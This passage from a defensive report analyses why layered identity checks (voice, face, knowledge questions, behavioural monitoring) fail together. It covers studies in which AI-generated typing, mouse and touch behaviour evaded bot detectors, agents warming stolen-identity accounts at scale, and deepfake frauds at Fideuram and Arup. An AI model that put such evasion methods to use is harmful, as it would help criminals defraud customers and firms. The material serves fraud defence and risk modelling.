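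An impostor is more likely to start with a customer's name and look for the pseudonymous account. To test this kind of search, the researchers compared 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At a setting where 99% of the proposed matches were right, their system found the accounts of 45% of the people, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. People who post more are easier to find. In a separate test on Reddit film forums, at a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were right, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

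Lermen and colleagues warn that people who openly link their profiles are probably easier to identify than most. An attacker could therefore probably find a smaller share of customers this way.

Language models can also infer facts that a person never stated. *SPARC* (2026) recounts how Staab and colleagues showed this in 2024, using 520 real Reddit profiles labelled with eight personal attributes. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues ran a group of AI agents over the posts of 250 Reddit users and collected an average of 86 attributes per user. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 inferences and agreed with every high-confidence inference, which made up 98% of the total. But they couldn't compare the inferences with the users' real lives, so a user who lied or joked could have misled both the system and the researchers.

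*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) checked its system's inferences against labels. The system correctly inferred 86.7% of attributes for synthetic users, and 84.6% of ages and sexes for 208 real Reddit users. It scored 92% on place of birth, but only for the synthetic users, and the scoring accepted correct answers that were less specific than the label. A bank that asks for a city of birth wouldn't accept a country. The system typically cited about 3% of a real user's posts as evidence, so a few careless posts can matter more than years of ordinary ones.

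Accuracy falls when the clues are weak or misleading. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model that saw only the advertisements shown to people picked the right age bracket 41% of the time, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common bracket, and it did poorly on income. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models confidently misjudged writers' ages when their style didn't fit the stereotype for their age. A wrong answer may get an attacker locked out, but an attacker who doesn't care which customer to rob can skip the doubtful cases and call only about people whose answers appear in several places.

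On the phone, a human impostor reading from notes may hesitate or stumble on a follow-up question, and an alert employee could notice. A language model with the same notes can answer at once in a cloned voice and produce a plausible excuse when it doesn't have the answer. None of these experiments included a live call, so they don't show how much this fluency would raise a bank's miss rate.

Language models help attackers less with out-of-wallet questions, because a customer's posts rarely reveal the size of last month's loan payment. The attacker usually needs the loan record, as in 2015. A bank that replaces questions about pets with questions about loans makes its check harder for an attacker who has only public information, but not for one who has bought a stolen credit file.

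### How a behavioural check works

The software behind a behavioural check first turns activity into measurable quantities called features. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (Amin and Di Iorio, 2025) describes the usual ones for typing: how long a key stays down, the time from releasing one key to pressing the next, and the time between successive presses. Mouse features might include speed and how much the path curves. Navigation features record which pages a customer opens and in what order. For spending, *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) lists amounts, times, locations and types of merchant.

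The software then builds a profile from the customer's earlier sessions. A simple profile holds the average of each feature and its standard deviation, which measures how much it usually varies. When a new session begins, the software calculates an anomaly score, which is higher the further the session departs from the profile. One basic version is:

score = √( Σᵢ ((xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the new session, μᵢ is the customer's average and σᵢ is the standard deviation. Suppose a customer holds each key down for 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and leaves 150 milliseconds between keys, with a standard deviation of 30. A session in which the customer has values of 115 and 195 is 1.5 standard deviations from the average on both features, so it scores about 2.1. A stranger with values of 130 and 240 scores about 4.2. With a threshold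 of 3, the software accepts the customer and flags the stranger.

Mahalanobis distance, one of the methods that Amin and Di Iorio compare, improves on this formula by accounting for features that vary together. A tired customer may hold keys longer and pause longer between them, which the simple formula counts as two separate deviations.

Customers also type differently with a sore hand, a new phone or a child on their lap. *LABBA* (2026) argues that fixed thresholds often fail for this reason. If a customer's behaviour varies a lot, the standard deviations are large and more strangers fall below the threshold. The paper lists several attacks, including replaying recorded behaviour, generating artificial behaviour with AI, and producing patterns that fall just inside the threshold.

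Checks on spending habits can also miss fraud in its early stages. *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* reports that card fraud usually starts with small payments that are hard to distinguish from ordinary shopping, and that large ones follow.

### Imitating people and imitating one person

Behavioural products can check whether a user is human or whether the user is the same person as before. A bot detector does the first by comparing the session with human behaviour in general, while a profile check does the second by comparing it with the customer's profile. A criminal who types by hand always passes the bot detector but may fail the profile check.

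An AI system should also find it easier to pass as human than as a particular customer. To pass as human, its behaviour only has to fall within the wide range that people produce, and it can learn from recordings that researchers have published of many people. Imitating a particular customer requires it to stay close to that customer's averages. Many customers have put their voices and faces online, but hardly anyone publishes their keystroke timings.

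*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) used public recordings to train models that generate human-like typing and mouse movement. It then trained detectors to separate real behaviour from fake and measured them by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors scored above 0.99 against older imitation software. They scored 0.68 for typing and 0.72 for mouse movement against the new models, even after training on examples of those models' output. Detectors trained only on older fakes did no better than chance, much like the voice detector that performed poorly on unfamiliar speech generators.

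The same researchers tested two kinds of check that websites use together, one for machine-like behaviour and one for signs that software is controlling the browser. In 12 sessions, the team generated human-like behaviour but used an ordinary automated browser, and the browser checks caught all 12. In another 12, they disguised the browser but left the behaviour machine-like, and the behavioural detector caught all 12. When they disguised both, the combined system caught none of 12. With so few sessions, the true detection rate could still be around 20%, but a defender who had tested only the partial disguises would have expected to catch every session.

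The generated behaviour still differed from human behaviour in the timing between actions. When a form revealed a new field, the agent took 3.3 to 4.2 seconds to react, while people took 2.2 to 9.0 seconds. This difference may be a useful signal, but the evidence is thin. The human data for the forms came from 11 sessions by six people, and the test of mouse movement used recordings from only three people.

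Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ActReal*, ran a similar experiment on phones. Tapping a screen moves the phone slightly, and some detectors check that the touch and the movement match. The researchers generated both signals and tested them against six detectors trained on examples of the attack, using a public dataset of 100 people. At a setting that rejected about 5% of genuine actions, the detectors accepted 77.5% of the generated ones on average. When given touch and movement data together, they still accepted 71.1%. A match between the signals is weak evidence of a human when one attacker controls both.

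In another test with 20 new participants and two phone models, the detectors accepted between 48% and 95% of generated actions, depending on the action and the signals available to them. The attack requires control over the phone's system software, and Wang and colleagues exclude banking apps from their claims because those apps have other defences.

In Nilforushan and Wang's experiments, the movement generator normally used five samples recorded from the person it was imitating, and the detectors accepted 83.5% of its output. When it had no samples, they accepted 77.9%. The samples made little difference, presumably because the researchers had trained every detector to separate humans from machines and none to recognise an individual. The experiments therefore don't show how often generated behaviour would pass as a particular customer's. Before a bank can use a vendor's miss rate for behavioural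 monitoring, it needs to know whether the product checks that the user is human or that the user is a particular customer.

### Customers who use agents

Some customers now let AI agents shop or book travel for them. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) points out that bot detection treats all traffic as either human or bot, and that agents need a category of their own. An agent that pays a bill at the customer's request is automated but authorized.

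A detector that looks at the right features can recognise today's ordinary agents fairly easily. Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, compared seven browsing agents with people on flight booking, shopping and forum tasks, and found that typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour separated the agents from people and from one another. A detector built on these differences caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found distinct patterns, with most agents using the keyboard much more than the mouse.

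The bank then has to decide what to do with the agents it recognises. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of genuine sessions, and customers' own agents start to carry out 5% of genuine sessions. If the bank flags every agent, it will flag 6.9% of genuine sessions, and agents will account for nearly three-quarters of those false alarms. Staff who see that many false alarms will probably start approving flagged sessions without checking them properly.

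If the bank accepts agents, typing and mouse movements won't distinguish a customer's agent from an impostor using the same product, because those features are characteristic of the product. The bank could keep a separate profile for agent sessions, but it would have to rely mainly on what the agent does, such as whom it pays and how much.

### What an attacker can't easily copy

Behavioural checks can collect evidence over a longer period than a test of one voice clip or one video, which is one good reason to expect them to hold up better. When Wang and colleagues had their detectors judge whole sessions, acceptance of the generated behaviour fell from 77.5% to between 50.5% and 63.5%, depending on how they combined the scores. A bank can compare weeks of activity, which gives it more chances to detect an agent's unusually regular pauses.

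The bank also holds data that the attacker may never see. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) notes that an attacker needs real transactions to learn how to imitate genuine card spending. The paper proposes an attack that learns by trial and error instead, but failed trials give the bank a chance to block the card. Wang and colleagues recommend that apps use information held on the server, such as which devices normally use an account and how often. An impostor who gets into the account can read its payment history, but not the bank's record of how the customer types.

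Spending checks have a further advantage, because a criminal usually has to depart from the customer's normal spending to steal a large amount quickly. A criminal who imitated that spending perfectly would send the usual sums to the usual shops and gain very little.

Impatient criminals also give themselves away by how quickly they try again. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) examines 2,880 payment histories, including cases where someone changed cards or devices to get around a refusal. In a cluster made up mostly of such cases, the typical gap between a refusal and the next adjusted attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours in histories well outside the cluster.

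A patient criminal can use the long history to their advantage. *TRIDENT-Seq* describes "account warming", in which someone slowly builds routine-looking activity on an account before misusing it. This is especially a problem when the criminal opened the account under a stolen identity, because the bank has no earlier behaviour by the real person to compare it with. Warming used to take weeks of someone's attention for each account, but an AI agent could do it for many accounts at once.

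## What the checks share: the causes of joint failure in three cases

The imaginary bank's four checks examine a voice, a face, a set of answers and a pattern of habits. A bug in one check's software wouldn't normally affect the other three, but an impostor can beat all four in one attempt. Reliability engineers have worked on the same problem in machinery since the 1970s. Their method of tracing joint failures to a common cause also works for fraud, with one important adjustment.

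### How one cause reaches several components

A nuclear plant keeps spare pumps and generators in case one breaks down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in its 2018 guidance that risk studies have recognised since 1975 that dependent failures can defeat this kind of redundancy. According to earlier guidelines that the NRC quotes, a common-cause failure needs both a root cause, which makes a component fail, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause.

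Suppose a crew paints a plant's backup diesel generator and gets paint on a moving part, which then sticks. The root cause is careless work. If the same crew follows the same instructions when it paints the second generator, the shared crew and instructions are the coupling factor, and both generators may fail in the next power cut. The NRC lists a generator failure due to paint among its examples of potential common-cause failures.

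The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) shorter definition, multiple failures of components "from shared root causes", leaves the link implicit. Naming the link separately is useful because a defender can sometimes break it without removing the root cause. For example, if different crews paint the two generators, one careless crew disables only one of them.

Engineers look for likely links between components by asking what they have in common. Other NRC guidance groups components that are similar in ways such as their task, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. A bank that buys its checks from four vendors has removed only one of these similarities, the shared manufacturer.

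The NRC's manual for its database of these events, *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), also requires the failures to happen close enough together in time to put the plant's safety function in doubt. For a bank, the equivalent is that the checks fail in the same attempt. If a voice check misses one impostor in March and a face check misses another in June, the checks may share a weakness, but neither miss alone gives an impostor access to the money.

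The NRC says plant operators have spent considerable resources trying to show that failures were isolated, often by testing the spare equipment successfully after the event or by pointing to differences between small parts. It doesn't accept a successful test as proof, because a spare that works today may still be exposed to whatever disabled the first machine. It prefers to look for the organisational failing behind the fault. If a page is missing from an emergency manual, for example, the NRC would record this as poor control of procedures and expect the operator to do more than replace the page.

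The NRC admits that its methods can overestimate or underestimate the risk, so this policy is partly a precaution. It is still useful for a bank that has lost money to a cloned voice, because even if the bank's face check then passes a test, the bank learns little about whether the same criminal could have beaten both checks.

### Four causes that reach all the checks

The bank's checks all use resemblance as proof of identity, so each accepts anyone who comes close enough to its stored reference, even someone who isn't the customer. Liveness detection is only a partial exception, because a criminal can pass it with their own live face.

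The checks also depend on information about the customer that may already be public. For example, a small business owner might give a half-hour video interview about growing up in Leeds and a first job at a bakery. The recording would give an attacker a voice to clone, a face to copy and the answers to two common security questions. A customer who has never posted anything is harder to imitate on all three checks. The checks will therefore tend to fail together for customers who have shared a lot publicly, even if every attacker is equally skilled. Stolen records have a similar effect, as the IRS breach showed.

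The attacker is another common cause. Unlike paint that ruins a generator, an attacker can deliberately target every safeguard. A criminal who knows that the bank has four checks can prepare for each of them, choose a customer who is easy to imitate, and call only when everything is ready. The checks then fail together, even if they share no technology, data or supplier, because the attacker prepared for all of them. Similarly, in the experiment with disguised web agents, the two kinds of check failed together only when the researchers had prepared for both.

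People who sell identity checks have noticed the same thing. In PYMNTS's *AI Finds the Cracks Between Login and Payment*, Zac Cohen of the identity company Trulioo says the main worry is an attacker who can produce a fake face, a fake voice and normal-looking behaviour "in one motion", rather than any single kind of fake. Cohen gives no figures, and Trulioo sells products meant to solve the problem, so the interview is better evidence of what the industry fears than of what criminals usually do.

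Finally, the bank's checks may share training data, software or hardware. If developers trained its voice and face detectors on fakes from the same period, both may do badly on fakes made with a new generation of software. Two products with different brand names may contain the same supplier's software. The customer's phone often provides the video, audio and typing data, so an attacker who controls the phone's software may be able to feed false signals to several checks at once.

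Reducing one of these links can strengthen another. PYMNTS criticises companies that use separate vendors for documents, bots and behaviour, because disconnected products may struggle to respond to an attack that touches all of them. A single vendor could compare the signals more easily, but a flaw in its software could then affect every check.

The table applies the four causes to the bank's checks.

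| Check | What the person must resemble | Where an attacker can find material | How an attacker can prepare | What it may share with other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | A stored recording | Interviews, podcasts, posted videos | Clone the voice before calling | Phone, supplier, age of training data |
| Face | A photograph on file | Posted photos and videos | Practise with the copied face | Phone, supplier, age of training data |
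| Knowledge questions | Answers on file | Posts, public records, stolen data | Collect the answers in advance | Records that other companies also use |
| Behavioural monitoring | Past sessions and spending | Little, unless the attacker has reached the account or device | Build up normal-looking activity slowly | Phone, supplier |

Behavioural monitoring is the least exposed of the four, provided that the product looks for the particular customer and not just for a human.

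### Three frauds

The three frauds below show how these causes combine. The victims were a bank, an engineering firm and a large number of employers, and in each case the attackers had to convince staff, who were relying on several confirmations at once. The frauds prove that apparently separate checks can fail together. But they are known because they worked, at least for a while, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

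### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman at the time received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who seemed to be a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction. The chairman believed it and told the finance department to arrange transfers totalling €95 million.

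The story was well designed. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the message said that technical problems prevented Intesa from sending the money itself, which gave the chairman a reason for a subsidiary to do it. The amount was large but normal for such deals, and Fideuram manages about €450 billion. After the call, the chairman received emails that appeared to come from the law firm, with details of the companies and accounts to pay.

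*Des escrocs ont utilisé un deepfake vocal généré par IA*, an article on a French technology site, adds that 11 forged documents supported the request, but Reuters doesn't mention them. The published accounts are less independent than they look, because the newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story and the other Italian reports largely retell it. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

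To the chairman, two people appeared to support the request through three channels. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) points out that the fraudsters didn't have to break into any computer system, because they staged all three channels convincingly. The message, the call and the emails therefore all came from the same source. The fraudsters also started every contact, so they decided who would appear to confirm the request and when. None of the reports mentions anyone ringing the real chief executive or the real lawyer, who, according to il Giornale, knew nothing about it.

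The voice was probably the most persuasive part. The chairman knew the lawyer personally and recognised the voice, which seems to have made the caller easier to trust. As Il Post notes, recordings of people with public roles are easy to find, and these people can often authorise large transfers.

The finance director, who had to carry out the transfers, was another apparent safeguard. Many companies require a second person to handle large payments so that one employee's mistake or dishonesty isn't enough to send the money. But the finance director's instructions came from the real chairman, so checking the chairman's identity would have found nothing wrong.

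The NRC also has a category for this in nuclear engineering. In an intersystem dependency, a system's chance of failing depends on what happened in the systems before it. At Fideuram, fooling the first person was enough to defeat the second person's check, because the second person relied on the first one's judgement and apparently had no separate evidence about the deal. Additional approvers given the same instruction by the chairman would have had the same problem.

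If the bank blamed only the cloned voice, it would fix one fault and leave a broader one in place. Judging by the published accounts, incoming messages and calls could count as confirmation of one another, and the chairman's word was then enough to send the money.

A check on the payments finally worked, but only after the money had left. According to il Giornale, Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm. Reuters says the bank quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, but doesn't say what the irregularities were.

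The recovery figures don't quite add up. Reuters reports that the authorities recovered about €53 million and that €36 million is still missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Il Giornale reports that a bank in China blocked and returned more than €40 million and that investigators found another €13 million in Portugal, so rounding may account for part of the gap. *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026), a later il Giornale article, puts the recovered total at €59 million, which does add up, though the newspaper may have got that figure by subtracting the missing money from the total. On either figure, Fideuram recovered more than half of the money, a good result given that it had let every payment through.

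The same article describes two other Italian banks that reported frauds involving cloned voices. At one, a deceived manager authorised about €24 million of transactions in May, and the money moved between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain before investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona. The other, a smaller bank, lost about €2 million, some of which turned up in Croatia. Prosecutors hadn't linked the three investigations when the article appeared. If different groups were responsible, the method of combining fake messages with cloned voices isn't limited to the gang that targeted Fideuram.

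### Arup, Hong Kong, 2024

According to Il Post's article on Fideuram, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, then joined a video meeting in which the chief financial officer appeared to confirm it. CNN reported in February 2024 that other familiar colleagues also seemed to be on the call and that all of them were fake. The employee had been suspicious from the start but put the doubts aside and sent about $25 million in 15 transfers.

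The colleagues seemed to be separate witnesses. In a real meeting with the finance chief and three other people the employee recognises, any of them could object if something were wrong, so their silence is some evidence that the request is real. In this meeting nobody could object, because the fraudsters had faked everyone except the employee. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings. Adding another fake colleague made the meeting more convincing but gave the employee no new evidence about whether the request was real.

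The first check worked, because the employee correctly suspected that the message was a phishing attempt. If the fraudsters had needed to pass both checks, that should have stopped the attack. But the employee treated the video meeting as a way to settle the doubt, so a convincing performance there overrode the suspicion raised by the message. Passing either check was now enough, and the fraudsters only needed the video to succeed.

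It's easy to dismiss a doubt like this by mistake, and sometimes dismissing it is right. Real executives do send odd messages, and an organisation can't stop work every time one looks suspicious. The video meeting would have been a reasonable way to resolve the doubt if the employee had arranged it through a known contact, but the reassurance came from the same people who had sent the suspicious message.

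The employee discovered the fraud by contacting the company's head office after making the transfers. Unlike the meeting, this put the employee in touch with people the fraudsters hadn't chosen. A single call to head office before the first transfer would probably have exposed the fraud without a deepfake detector.

### North Korean remote workers

An employer hiring remote staff has more time than a bank taking a phone call, and usually runs more checks. It may ask for identity documents, order a background check, hold several video interviews, look at earlier work and contact references. North Korean IT workers have passed these checks under false identities to earn money for their government.

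In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges over one such operation. According to the department, the operation's members used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and 2024. They set up shell companies with websites to make the workers seem connected to legitimate US businesses. Accomplices in the United States received the employers' laptops and let the workers operate them from abroad.

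One organisation had arranged the applicant's documents, work history and American delivery address, though an employer might see them as separate evidence. The background check uses records that the organisation doesn't control, but it looks up the person whose identity the applicant is using. If that person is real and has no criminal record, the check correctly comes back clean without showing whether the applicant is that person.

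KnowBe4, a security training company, described in July 2024 how it had hired one of these workers. The background check came back clear because the identity belonged to a real American. In four video interviews, the person on screen matched the photograph in the application, which was a stock picture altered with AI. Each interview compared the applicant with a picture the applicant had provided, so a fifth interview would probably have added little.

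References and work samples can have the same weakness. In a 2022 advisory, the US State Department, Treasury and FBI told freelance websites to watch for several developer accounts receiving high ratings from one client account in a short time, especially if the developer accounts use similar documents. A good rating normally comes from a client who has no reason to lie, but workers who also control the client account can rate themselves.

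Even a check that requires someone to turn up in person can fail if local people help the operation. Three Americans pleaded guilty in November 2025 to helping overseas IT workers get jobs using the Americans' identities. The Justice Department said that two of them had taken employers' drug tests for the workers. A face swap or cloned voice could not have passed those tests. These schemes also began before convincing live deepfakes were widely available, so AI can't be the whole explanation. The checks failed together because an organisation found out what an employer would ask for and supplied each item. Generative AI makes some of that work easier, including producing photographs and application letters, and may let a smaller group do it.

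Most of the checks that caught these workers relied on evidence from outside the application. At KnowBe4, security software detected malware on the new employee's laptop soon after it arrived, and staff cut the machine off the same evening. The company said it had lost no data. The alarm depended on what the worker did with the computer, so a better photograph or a cleaner background check wouldn't have prevented it. A more patient worker who just did the job and collected the salary wouldn't have set it off.

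Investigators have also found links between jobs at different companies. In July 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona resident to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers who had obtained jobs at 309 US companies. Agents had seized more than 90 laptops from the defendant's home. Each employer had sent a computer to an American address that looked normal in its own records. Someone who compared the records of several employers could have seen that their supposedly unrelated staff shared an address.

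## The mathematics of joint failure

To set its transfer limits, the imaginary bank needs to know how often all four checks will fail together. Its separate tests, which gave miss rates of 20%, 10%, 40% and 25%, show only that the joint miss rate is between zero and 10%. To narrow that range, the bank needs to measure how much the misses overlap.

### The formula for two checks

For two checks, one formula gives the joint miss rate exactly:

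joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, so p₁p₂ is the joint miss rate under independence. The rest of the formula corrects for overlap. φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns, one for each check, with a 1 for every attack the check missed and a 0 for every attack it stopped. The square root is the product of the columns' standard deviations.

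The bank's voice check misses 20% of impostors and its face check misses 10%, so if the misses were independent, 2% of impostors would get past both. A correlation of φ between the misses adds φ × √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.12φ to the joint miss rate, or 1.2 percentage points for every 0.1 of φ.

For this pair, φ can't reach 1. That would require the two checks to miss exactly the same attacks, and the voice check misses twice as many as the face check. The misses overlap most when every impostor who beats the face check also beats the voice check. The joint miss rate is then 10%, and φ is (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.12 = 0.67. In general, if p₁ is the smaller miss rate:

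maximum φ = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / ( p₂(1 − p₁) ) )

φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. A φ of 0.5 is three-quarters of the maximum for the bank's voice and face checks, but half the maximum for two checks with equal miss rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of the checks on AI agents' actions, therefore reports φ both on its own and as a fraction of its maximum.

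The conditional miss rate is easier to interpret than φ. Among attacks that one check misses, it is the share that a second check also misses, which equals the joint miss rate divided by the first check's miss rate. Suppose φ for the voice and face checks is a mild-sounding 0.25. The joint miss rate is then 5%, made up of the 2% expected if the checks were independent and 3% from their correlation. The face check therefore misses 5/20, or 25%, of the impostors who beat the voice check, which is two and a half times its overall miss rate of 10%.

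Adding the face check to the voice check cuts the share of successful attacks from 20% to 5%. If the two checks failed independently, the share would fall to 2%. A conditional miss rate depends on which check the impostor is assumed to have beaten. The face check misses 25% of the impostors who beat the voice check, while the voice check misses 50% of those who beat the face check.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the formula describes two checks judging the same input side by side. When checks run one after another, an early one may change what a later one sees. Similarly, at Arup, the video meeting changed how the employee judged the suspicious message. In such cases, only a test of the whole sequence gives the joint miss rate.

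### Why separately built components fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make components' failures correlated, even when the components share no parts and the people who built them had no contact.

They illustrate this with two similar coins. Someone picks one of two conditions at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other, so each lands tails half the time overall. The coins don't affect each other, but both land tails ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. If the first coin lands tails, the 60% condition is more likely, which makes tails more likely for the second coin.

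Eckhardt and Lee were studying programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They call the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input θ (theta), so a hard input has a high θ. Two separately written programs then fail together with probability:

joint failure rate = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and is zero only if every input is equally hard. That almost never happens, so programs written by teams that have never met will on average fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

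Programs that rarely fail can still fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a worked example in which 99% of inputs cause no trouble for any program. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time, over a hundred times as often. Nearly all failures happen on a few hard inputs, so when one program fails, there is a 64% chance that the other does too.

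The same correlation makes adding more programs less useful. Eckhardt and Lee considered systems that decide by majority vote among programs that each fail 1 time in 5,000 on average. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty they thought plausible, it took 17. They had no data on how difficulty actually varies, so that number is only an illustration.

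For the bank, each input is an attack, and how hard it is to stop depends on how well the criminal has prepared and how much the customer has revealed.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

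The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. The number of joint failures was about 100 standard deviations above expectation, so chance can't explain the excess.

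One pair also shows why φ can mislead. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed together in a million tests, but program 20 failed every test that program 8 failed. The overlap was as large as it could be, yet φ is only 0.59, because program 20 also failed 613 other tests. The conditional failure rate makes the dependence obvious, since program 20 failed 0.09% of all tests but 100% of the tests that program 8 failed.

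Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed all 37 of those tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. But that mistake made programs fail together on only eight tests. Knowing that two components share a flaw is therefore not enough to predict how often it will make both fail.

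In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. The experiment covered only one short program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs.

Redundancy still helped on average in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues note that when Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. But some trios were less reliable than some single programs, so a bank still has to test its own layered checks even if such checks work well on average.

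### When different methods find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the programs find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption. If teams use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the formula becomes:

joint failure rate = (average θ for method A) × (average θ for method B) + covariance of the two θs

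The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both components. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two fail together less often than independent components would.

This fits the bank better, because a voice check and a set of questions work in different ways. Suppose half of its impostors have a good voice clone but no stolen records, and the other half have stolen records but no clone. The voice check misses 38% of the first group and 2% of the second. The questions miss 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. Across all impostors, the voice check still misses 20% and the questions miss 40%. If the two checks fail independently within each group, 2.6% of impostors get past both, compared with the 8% given by multiplying the overall rates.

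Suppose that AI tools and a market in stolen data let every impostor have both. The voice check misses 38% of them, the questions miss 70%, and 27% get past both. All the attacks are now equally hard to detect, so the checks are independent and φ rises from −0.28 to zero, but ten times as many impostors succeed. A low φ is reassuring only if each check's miss rate is also low.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. They also warn against choosing a method just because it is different. A second check that catches some attacks the first misses, but misses most attacks overall, may add less than a more accurate check that resembles the first.

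### The bank's impostors as a mixture

The simplest way to apply these models to the bank is to divide its impostors into two groups and assume that the checks fail independently within each group. Suppose 10% are equipped impostors, and each check misses 90% of them. To keep the overall miss rates unchanged, the checks must miss 12.2%, 1.1%, 34.4% and 17.8% of the other impostors. The voice check's overall miss rate, for example, is still 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 12.2% = 20%.

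The table follows 1,000 impostors through the checks.

| Check | Equipped impostors left | Other impostors left | Total left | Miss rate among those who reach the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | |
| Voice | 90 | 110 | 200 | 20% |
| Face | 81 | 1.2 | 82 | 41% |
| Knowledge questions | 73 | 0.4 | 73 | 89% |
| Behavioural monitoring | 66 | 0.1 | 66 | 90% |

The joint miss rate is 6.6%, about 33 times the 0.2% that multiplication gives. Almost everyone who succeeds is an equipped impostor.

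The voice and face checks stop nearly all the unequipped impostors, so most of the impostors who reach the later checks are equipped. Behavioural monitoring misses 90% of the impostors who reach it, although it would stop 75% of all impostors if it came first. A manager who looked only at the attacks that reach it might think the product was broken, but replacing it with another product that has the same weakness would not help.

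The voice and face checks have a joint miss rate of 8.2%, so φ is (0.082 − 0.02) / 0.12 ≈ 0.52, compared with a maximum of 0.67.

The joint miss rate depends heavily on how many impostors are equipped. If only 5% are, and the overall miss rates stay the same, the joint rate falls to 3.4%. If 1% are, it falls to 0.8%, which is still four times the rate the bank expected.

The calculation also assumes that everyone in a group is alike. Littlewood and colleagues, who analyse the same kind of division for software, expect some inputs within each group to be harder than others. If the same is true of impostors, the checks' misses will also be correlated within the groups, and 6.6% will probably be too low.

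### How many independent checks the bank really has

Most managers would struggle to interpret a φ of 0.52. Yang proposes a more intuitive measure, multiplication-equivalent layers, which is the number of independent checks that would give the joint miss rate observed:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for n checks is the nth root of their product. The bank's four miss rates multiply to 0.002, so g is the fourth root of 0.002, or 0.211. The bank therefore has ln(0.066) / ln(0.211) = 1.75 multiplication-equivalent layers. Its four checks give as much protection as 1.75 independent ones that each miss 21.1% of attacks.

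If the misses overlapped as much as possible, the result would still usually be above 1. The joint miss rate would then equal the lowest separate miss rate, which gives the floor:

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 only if all the miss rates are equal. For the bank, it is ln(0.10) / ln(0.211) = 1.48, because the face check does better than a typical check. Yang also rescales the result so that the floor becomes 0 and full independence becomes 1. The bank scores (1.75 − 1.48) / (4 − 1.48), or about 0.11, so its checks are much closer to complete overlap than to independence.

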